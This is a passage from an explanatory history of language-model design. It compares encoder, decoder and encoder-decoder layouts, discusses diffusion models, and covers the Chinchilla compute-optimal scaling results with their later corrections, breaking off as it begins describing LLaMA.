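| Ordinary decoder | Fill gaps | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix decoder | Fill gaps | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Fill gaps | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

With pre-training alone, the ordinary decoder came first and the encoder-decoder was more than four points behind, though every model still scored close to chance on the T0 tasks. Fine-tuning reversed the order, and the encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps led on both collections of tasks, by nine points over the ordinary decoder on the T0 tasks. With only 42 billion tokens of pre-training and the same fine-tuning, it scored 53.7 on the T0 tasks, more than the ordinary decoder scored after 168 billion.

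On the EleutherAI tasks, though, its lead was less than a point. Wang and colleagues suspected that the prompts caused the difference between the two groups of tasks, since OpenAI had tuned the original prompts to suit GPT-3. The difference remained when they used the same prompts for both groups, so it came mainly from the tasks themselves. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, favoured the ordinary decoder especially strongly, as expected, since the task is almost identical to next-token training. The choice of layout therefore depended on what people would use the model for, and to some extent on which tests they preferred.

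As a compromise, Wang and colleagues also took an ordinary decoder trained on 168 billion tokens, switched its mask to that of a prefix decoder, and trained it to fill in missing text. It reached a given loss on that task 3.3 times faster than a model trained from scratch, so a developer could produce both kinds of model with about 1.3 times the compute needed for one. After another 51 billion tokens and multitask fine-tuning, the converted model scored 54.9 on the T0 tasks. Decoders that continued next-token training for those 51 billion tokens scored about 52. Converting an encoder-decoder into a decoder worked worse than training a decoder from scratch.

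UL2, which Tay and colleagues at Google published in 2022, mixed several training tasks in one run, including filling gaps in text and continuing it, to avoid choosing between them. With an encoder-decoder, the mixture gave better results than either task alone, but it was more complicated to implement and may have made training less efficient.

BigScience still chose the ordinary decoder for BLOOM, although its own experiment had favoured an encoder-decoder for the multitask fine-tuning that later produced BLOOMZ.

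### Two comparisons from 2025

These experiments each tested only one or two sizes, so they couldn't show whether one layout would gain an advantage as models grew. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained both layouts in five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. This time they matched the layouts by total parameters, gave both the rotary position method and other recent improvements, and trained them on 1.6 trillion tokens. The encoder-decoders used half of each sequence as input, so they learned from only 0.8 trillion.

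Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On text like the training data, the decoder-only models' perplexity fell with an exponent of 0.20 for training compute and 0.17 for parameters. On text from other sources, the exponents were 0.24 for compute and 0.20 for parameters. Ignoring any constant term in the fit, an exponent of 0.20 means that ten times the compute divides perplexity by about 1.6. The encoder-decoders had similar exponents, so both designs improved at similar rates with scale.

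At equal size, the decoder-only models had lower perplexity but took about twice as much compute to train. At equal compute, the two designs had almost the same perplexity. Zhang and colleagues then compared them on the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest perplexity that any model reached for each amount of compute. Encoder-decoders were slightly better at the low end, and decoder-only models were better across nearly all the rest of the frontier. The gap was small, but it is the best evidence that the decoder-only design makes somewhat better use of a large pre-training budget.

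The scores on 13 sets of tasks show the same reversal that Wang and colleagues had found. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, pre-training only | 20.0 | 35.1 |
| Decoder, pre-training only | 31.1 | 43.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, after instruction tuning | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder, after instruction tuning | 58.3 | 59.0 |
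| Decoder, tuned with a two-sided view of the input | 63.0 | 62.5 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, removed the encoder-decoder's 11-point deficit in zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no examples. Which design scored higher after tuning depended on model size, and at 2 billion parameters the ordinary decoder led by almost four points zero-shot. The encoder-decoder's clearer advantage was speed, since each token passes through only one of its two stacks. It scored highest for a given amount of computation when running.

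The last row of the table matches Raffel and colleagues' finding at 70 times the size. Letting a decoder's input tokens attend to one another during tuning raised its zero-shot score by nearly five points, without a second stack. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that decoders look better after pre-training mainly because the tests resemble their training task. Perplexity did not predict which models would tune well, so the design with the best loss curve may not be the best one after tuning.

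*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made the corresponding comparison between decoders and BERT-style encoders. Its Ettin suite has pairs of models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in a pair have the same layers and are trained on the same data in the same order. They differ only in the attention mask and the training task. Earlier comparisons had used models that also differed in data, size or training method.

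Encoders did better on classification, and decoders did better on generation. On MNLI, a classification test, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 percent and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. On tasks that require generation, the 400-million-parameter decoder beat the 1-billion-parameter encoder. Encoders still did better on some multiple-choice tests, which are closer to classification. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 percent and the decoder of the same size scored 33.6.

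Weller and colleagues also trained each finished encoder on the decoder's task, and each finished decoder on the encoder's, for 50 billion tokens. The converted models did not catch up with those that had trained on the task from the start. A converted 400-million-parameter decoder came close in web search, scoring 41.4 against the encoder's 42.2. But for encoders converted into decoders, the gap widened with model size, reaching more than six points at 1 billion parameters.

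This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that conversion takes relatively little compute. The amount of retraining probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues retrained their decoder on 51 billion tokens, 30 percent of what it had already processed, while the 50 billion tokens used to retrain the Ettin models were only about 2.5 percent for most of them. Wang and colleagues also tested their converted model only after multitask fine-tuning, which tends to reduce performance gaps between models.

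### Encoders and diffusion models today

Encoders remain common wherever the output is a label or a vector. A search system uses an encoder to turn every document into a vector in advance, then encodes each query and finds the documents whose vectors are closest. A hotel-booking site can sort millions of reviews with a small encoder, which costs far less to run than a model with billions of parameters. According to Weller and colleagues, users downloaded BERT-Base 90 million times from Hugging Face in March 2025, more than six years after its release.

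Converted decoders with at least 7 billion parameters led the main leaderboard for text embeddings. Weller and colleagues think that an encoder with 3 billion would probably beat them, but they are extrapolating from models of up to 1 billion, and few groups have trained encoders large enough to check.

The more serious challenge to next-token prediction may come from diffusion language models, which use BERT's gap-filling to generate text. The most successful kind trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, from almost none to all, and learns to restore them. It generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling in several at a time, in any order, using context on both sides. This can be very fast, but the model cannot use the simple form of caching, because each new token can change the vectors of all the others.

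Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained diffusion language models with up to 11 billion parameters. They found that, for the same compute, a diffusion model needs two to five times as much text as a next-token model and should be correspondingly smaller. This is a disadvantage when compute is scarce, but it may matter less when new text is scarce, because diffusion models seem to tolerate much more repetition. By their formula, a 10-billion-parameter model could train on the same 1 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise, though this is far beyond any of their training runs.

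The paper, an initial draft from October 2025, describes commercial diffusion models with strong results in coding and mathematics, and an open diffusion model, LLaDA, that competes with next-token models of its class. Diffusion may plausibly be useful when training data is scarce, but the paper gives no reason yet to expect it to replace next-token training in general. These experiments can't show whether the diffusion models of 2026 have closed the gap.

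### One stack and GPT-3's example

Some evidence supports the argument that the decoder-only design spread because it is simpler. An encoder-decoder has about twice as many parameters to hold in memory as a decoder-only model trained with the same compute, and Wang and colleagues estimate that cross-attention between the encoder and decoder adds about 10 percent more computation. Designers of an encoder-decoder must also decide which part of each text counts as input. Zhang and colleagues found training less stable with their encoder-decoders and added a rescaling step to control the instability.

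None of these problems looks decisive. Raffel and colleagues shared one set of parameters between the encoder and decoder and lost only half a point on GLUE, so most of the extra memory can be avoided. Zhang and colleagues' encoder-decoders processed more examples per second than their decoder-only models, both in training and in use. Meta's OPT diverged repeatedly during training even though it has a single stack.

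The remaining explanation is GPT-3's example. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to decoders mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failing in encoder-decoders. They were making a case for encoder-decoders, and the effect of GPT's success on tools and talent is hard to measure. But the history fits their view. Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3, so it never had to choose an architecture. EleutherAI's standard tests reused prompts that OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3. As researchers worked more on decoders, they also made them larger and trained them for longer, until decoders led even in text embeddings, where encoders of equal size do better.

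The decoder probably replaced BERT as the general-purpose model mostly on technical merit, since BERT can't easily generate text or cache its computations. Its success over T5 owes more to precedent. In 2020 the decoder's one clear advantage over T5 was that people could prompt it without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 had just made prompting popular. Most of that advantage disappeared once developers began to fine-tune nearly every model they released, but by then they had spent years learning to use decoders and writing software for them. The small lead that Zhang and colleagues found for decoders on the compute-optimal frontier could still justify the choice for the largest models. But their comparison stops at 8 billion parameters and Wang and colleagues' at 11 billion, so neither tests the architectures at GPT-3's size.

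## Chinchilla and the balance of parameters and data, 2022

GPT-3's successors kept its decoder-only design and added parameters, but the amount of training text hardly changed. AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed the largest models of the time and argued that developers were using their compute inefficiently. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the model sizes and token counts in that paper.

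| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

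Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but did hardly better on several tests. It scored 76.6 percent on LAMBADA, against 76.2 for GPT-3, and 47.9 percent on RACE-h, against 46.8. Its clearest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where it scored 78.2 percent, against 60.5 for GPT-3.

Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, was larger still, with 540 billion parameters. It trained on 780 billion tokens, which was only 1.4 tokens per parameter despite the extra text. DeepMind had published its argument against such models a few days earlier.

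### Three ways to find the best size

A developer usually knows how many chips it has and for how long, and it can train its largest model only once. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore asked which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways.

Their first method follows each model through training. A model with 1 billion parameters has used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after 10 billion tokens and twice that after 20 billion, and its loss falls along the way. Small models improve quickly and then level off, while large ones reach a lower loss after using more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest, and plotted loss against compute for every run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked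 the run with the lowest loss. These points form the lower edge, or envelope, of the curves. Each gives the best model size N for an amount of compute C, and a power law fitted to them shows how N grows with C.

For the second method, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. With 10²¹ FLOP, a 1-billion-parameter model can process 167 billion tokens, but a 10-billion-parameter model can process only 17 billion. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small to make good use of so much text, and those to the right use up the compute before they have learned enough. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law to the nine results.

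The third method uses a formula for the loss of any combination of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, since even perfect knowledge of English does not settle whether "Leiden is beautiful in" continues with "spring" or "summer". The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a limited number of training tokens. A fitting program chose the five constants that best matched the final losses of the runs, giving less weight to runs far from the formula. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

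| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best model for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 800 billion parameters, 0.12 trillion tokens |

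(The token count in the third row and both figures in the last are calculated.) DeepMind estimated that ten times the compute calls for about three times the parameters and three times the tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' rule calls for 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. That rule would have made Gopher almost three times larger than it was, so developers had been following it in making models larger, but not nearly as large as it called for.

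The equal-compute method gave similar exponents for N on two other kinds of text, 0.50 on C4 web pages and 0.53 on code. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.9 billion. They trained models very close to both sizes, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

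For a model the size of GPT-3, the estimates call for more than ten times as much text as OpenAI used, but the paper gives inconsistent amounts. Its main table, which uses the envelope method, gives 3.7 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model. The text beside it gives 4.2 trillion, which is closer to the 4.3 trillion from the equal-compute method. These amounts correspond to between 21 and 25 tokens per parameter, and the popular figure of 20 is rounded from such results. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for PaLM would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens.

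### Deriving the optimum from the formula

The best size follows from the third method's formula with a little calculus. For a fixed compute budget, C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which happens when

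α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, making the model 1 percent larger reduces the size penalty by exactly as much as losing 1 percent of the tokens increases the data penalty. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

How quickly N and D should grow with compute therefore depends only on α and β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is 1/G² at every scale. A fixed rule such as 20 tokens per parameter is exact only in that case. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the best ratio rises slowly with compute.

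The same constants give the penalties for Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test its estimates, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

| | Size penalty, A/N^α | Data penalty, B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data penalty is about five times its size penalty. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.03, while training on nearly five times as many tokens lowers it by 0.09. According to the formula, Chinchilla is still larger than the best size, since its data penalty is twice its size penalty. This agrees with the estimate of 40 billion parameters in the third row of the earlier table.

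### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the vector length, 8,192 instead of 16,384. Halving the length makes the model about a quarter of the size, because the number of parameters per layer depends on the square of the length. Chinchilla's training text came from the same collection as Gopher's, MassiveText, in slightly different proportions. Web pages made up 45 percent, books 30 percent, and C4, news, code and Wikipedia the rest. Even with 1.4 trillion tokens, training made only 1.24 passes through the web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia, and less than one through every other source.

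Training Chinchilla took about as much compute as training Gopher. The approximation C ≈ 6ND gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, though DeepMind's counts for Gopher are higher, at 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³.

Most of the comparison is based on two large collections of tests. MMLU has exam-style questions with four possible answers each, covering 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a set of varied language tasks that many researchers contributed.

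| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% | – |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | – | – |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 72.3% | 61.3% | 71.2% | – |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
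| Winogrande, no examples | 74.9% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| PIQA, no examples | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

Chinchilla's MMLU score also exceeded the 63.4 percent that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. Its results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions are probably the most instructive. Chinchilla recalled more facts than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, although good recall had seemed to be a benefit of size. This was presumably because its training data contained more facts and repeated them more often. The gains were much smaller on HellaSwag and absent on PIQA, where models with very different sizes and amounts of training all scored about 82 percent.

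Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and tied in two. It lost in college mathematics (32 percent against 37), econometrics (39 against 43), moral scenarios (37 against 40) and formal logic (33 against 36). Neither model scored far above the 25 percent expected from guessing in these four subjects, so the differences may be mostly noise. Chinchilla was eight points better at both elementary and high-school mathematics, which makes a general weakness in mathematics unlikely. It lost to Gopher on four of 62 BIG-bench tasks (ambiguous headlines, dark humour, mathematical induction and logical arguments).

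Chinchilla's lower loss did not make its text less toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 samples from Chinchilla without a prompt, and an automatic classifier gave them a mean toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. On a test of matching pronouns to people in various occupations, Chinchilla's accuracy was about eight or nine points higher than Gopher's for female and neutral pronouns but only three points higher for male ones.

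The new balance of size and data may not explain all of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. DeepMind also switched to AdamW, a newer algorithm for updating the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Together, these changes lowered the loss of a 680-million-parameter test model, but nobody trained a second Gopher with them to find out how much of the difference they account for. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales. Still, Chinchilla's leads of 7.6 points on MMLU and 10.7 on BIG-bench are large for two models trained with the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla also takes less compute to run.

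### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the small adjustments near the end reduce the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured losses along the way. After 10 billion tokens, training was therefore still making large adjustments, and the loss was higher than if the schedule had ended there. DeepMind found that a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly harmed results.

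Their other explanation was model size. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The line of best results bends slightly as compute grows, so a fit to small models gives the wrong slope for large ones.

The explanation about schedules was plausible, but DeepMind had shown only that a bad schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best model size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' set-up on two collections of web text, then changed one thing at a time. They started from the original exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

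| Set-up | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with learning rate and batch size tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

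The biggest change came from counting the compute used by the network's final matrix multiplication, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. Omitting it understated compute by about 10 percent for the largest models in the experiment but by about 90 percent for the smallest, so small models appeared to use far less compute than they did.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the optimal training run for the smallest models. Those models therefore trained on too many tokens, which made the optimal amount of data seem to grow too slowly with compute and the optimal model size seem to grow too fast.

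Matching the learning-rate decay to each training run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this change was important. Porian and colleagues then removed the decay, tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, and got almost exactly DeepMind's result. Developers still have a good reason to use decay, because it lowered the loss, and did so more at larger compute budgets. At Chinchilla's compute budget, Porian and colleagues' fit gives an optimal model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's, but this is a long extrapolation from models of at most 901 million parameters.

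Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' exclusion of embedding parameters, combined with the small size of their models. The largest model in DeepMind's study is 359 times the size of the smallest with embeddings counted and 587 times without, so model size appears to grow faster when embeddings are excluded. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study using Kaplan and colleagues' counting method and range of model sizes, they obtained an exponent close to 0.73.

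These two explanations mostly agree, since the embedding table and the final layer both hold a large share of a small model's parameters, and that share becomes negligible as models grow. Pearce and Song did not find the warmup problem, perhaps because their training experiments used models of no more than 5 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' rule had shaped the design of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but much of its error came from details that matter only in much smaller models.

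### Errors in the fitted formula

DeepMind's study also had mistakes. The third method's estimate of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute did not agree well with the estimates from the other two methods. Using the third method's constants, a 175-billion-parameter model would need 12 trillion tokens, or 69 per parameter.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs.

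The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data penalty 13 percent too large. The more serious problem was that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. The DeepMind team confirmed this.

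The early stop also explains why the paper gave a range of just 0.454 to 0.455 for the third method's exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own range is about 50 times wider, and their corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

It gives an exponent of 0.51 for N and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The correction also changes the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla:

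| | Gopher: size and data penalties | Chinchilla: size and data penalties | Predicted advantage for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Corrected constants | 0.05 and 0.13 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.03 |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla is almost exactly the best size for its compute, but the predicted difference in loss is half what the published formula gave. The data penalty shrank because the fitting program had attributed too much of the loss to a shortage of text and too little to E. Losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01, which is too coarse for judging a single run but probably good enough for a fit to 240 runs.

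In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's list of models do not match the layers and vector lengths given beside them. All 50 counts differ from those the standard formula gives, by 7 percent on average and 15 percent at most. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduces 44 of them. Fits using the reported counts and the counts from each formula all gave a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

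Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the best ratio but leaves it equally steady across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters makes the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because it changes small models much more than large ones. Leaving out the embeddings has a similar effect, so the result supports Pearce and Song's account of where Kaplan and colleagues went wrong.

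### Changing the form of the law

All these corrections kept the assumption that size and data contribute separately to the loss. In DeepMind's formula, adding a billion parameters to a model of a given size lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 runs from an earlier study, Farseer, and found that it does not hold. Parameters and tokens each lower the loss more when there is more of the other. They proposed a formula with one extra exponent:

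L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The best value of k was 0.41 on the Farseer runs and 0.31 on Meta's own 134 runs. The new formula was much better at predicting the loss of models with an unusual balance of size and data. On Meta's runs, it also cut the average error for three much larger models from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, but on the largest Farseer models the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

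The best size can still be derived the same way, because raising the sum to a power does not move its lowest point. But a fit with a free k gives different values of A, B, α and β, which can lead to very different advice. On the Farseer data, DeepMind's formula gives a nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters, while the new one gives a ratio that falls as compute grows. With ten times more compute than the largest run in the data, the two recommendations already differ by a factor of about ten. Videau and colleagues also estimated slopes directly from the measured losses, without assuming either formula, and these too suggest a falling ratio. On Meta's own runs, the new formula gives a rising ratio. On DeepMind's original data, k was close to 1, so the two formulas performed about equally well.

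The choice of formula also affects E, which DeepMind interpreted as the unpredictability of natural text. On the same Farseer runs, E is 0.45 with DeepMind's formula and 0.03 with Meta's. Text cannot be as predictable as 0.03 implies, and Videau and colleagues do not claim that it is. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a fixed minimum from a penalty that shrinks very slowly. Any final limit on language models inferred from these curves is equally uncertain.

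DeepMind's formula also leaves out batch size. A developer can process the same number of tokens in many small batches or a few large ones, and the choice affects the loss. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, which reduces to DeepMind's form when the batch size is optimal for the number of tokens, D. In one large set of runs, the optimal batch size grew as D^0.57, so training on ten times as many tokens calls for batches nearly four times as large. DeepMind said only that it had chosen its batch sizes by "well-tested heuristics". Schaipp also found that the constants for model size differed considerably between two sets of runs, which he attributed to differences in how the developers had trained the models.

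DeepMind's formula is also limited to training on fresh text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed one that covers repeated text as well and gives DeepMind's optimum when new data costs nothing.

### How much the exact ratio matters

The result that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate has held up well. Two of DeepMind's three methods produced it originally, and the third did after Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit. Porian and colleagues got the same result from new models trained on other text, and nobody in this debate still defends the exponent of 0.73.

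The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. Porian and colleagues' best ratios ranged from 11 to 22 on one dataset and from 14 to 16 on the other. They note that the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found higher ratios than DeepMind's. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers found that better text lowers the best ratio. A ratio of 20 is about right for models like DeepMind's, trained on similar web text and books with around 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Given Videau and colleagues' results, however, it is a poor guide to training runs a hundred times larger, or to a different training recipe, unless the developer first repeats the experiment at small scale.

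Missing the best ratio by a moderate amount costs very little, however. The corrected formula gives these losses for different ways of spending Chinchilla's compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 1.992 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 5 | 1.978 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 |
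| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 1.994 |

The first and last rows are the least reliable, since formulas like DeepMind's are least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance. Near the optimum, the loss barely changes. A ratio four times too high or too low raises it by about 0.005, which is less than the error in reading a single run from DeepMind's plot. This is why researchers have had trouble agreeing on the exact optimum, and why their disagreement matters little at this scale. Gopher's ratio was off by a factor of nearly 20, which is enough to matter. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would perform almost as well as Chinchilla for the same training compute and take half as much compute to run.

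## LLaMA and training small models for longer, 2023

DeepMind's rule minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute a model uses after training, about 2N operations per token. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has used as much compute as training it, since 2N × 3D = 6ND. GPT-3 reaches that point after 900 billion tokens.

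In February 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta argued in *LLaMA* that the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it when the model has many users. They wanted the model that was cheapest to run at a given level of performance, even if a larger one could reach that level with less training. DeepMind's results suggest training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion.

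Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model with 6.7 billion parameters would match the 10-billion-parameter one after training on about 320 billion tokens, which would take 7 percent more training compute. The smaller model would use a third less compute for each token when in use, so the savings would make up for the extra training compute after about 120 billion tokens.

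### Four sizes

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,432 |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,432 |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 |

The largest LLaMA is nearly the same size as Chinchilla and was trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so only the smaller models test the argument for longer training. LLaMA-13B, the usual example, took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, and needs about a thirteenth as much compute as GPT-3 to generate each token.

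Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 GPUs. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, including 777 for the four final training runs.

### Text anyone could download

Meta used only data that it considered publicly available. For the 1.4-trillion-token runs, the last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

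| Source | Share of training | Passes | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 1.10 | 853 billion |
| C4 | 15% | 1.06 | 198 billion |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 98 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 26 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 28 billion |
| arXiv (scientific preprints) | 2.5% | 1.06 | 33 billion |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 1.03 | 27 billion |

Web pages make up 82 percent of LLaMA's training mix, the same share as in GPT-3's. The mix includes both C4 and another filtered version of Common Crawl because models performed better with both in early experiments.

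The Common Crawl text came from five collections between 2017 and 2020. CCNet removed repeated lines and pages that were not in English. It then scored each page with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and dropped those with poor scores, which tend to be lists, spam or broken text. Meta then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, and discarded those that didn't look like references. OpenAI had deliberately kept some low-scoring pages when it filtered with a classifier.

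The team kept only GitHub projects under three permissive licences and removed files with odd line lengths or too few letters and digits. It stripped bibliographies from the preprints and sorted Stack Exchange answers by user votes. Wikipedia came in 20 languages. The books came from Project Gutenberg and from Books3, a collection of copied books in the Pile, so "publicly available" did not mean that the copyright owners had agreed to the use.

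### Three borrowed design choices

LLaMA is a decoder-only transformer with three changes from the original design, all of which earlier models had used.

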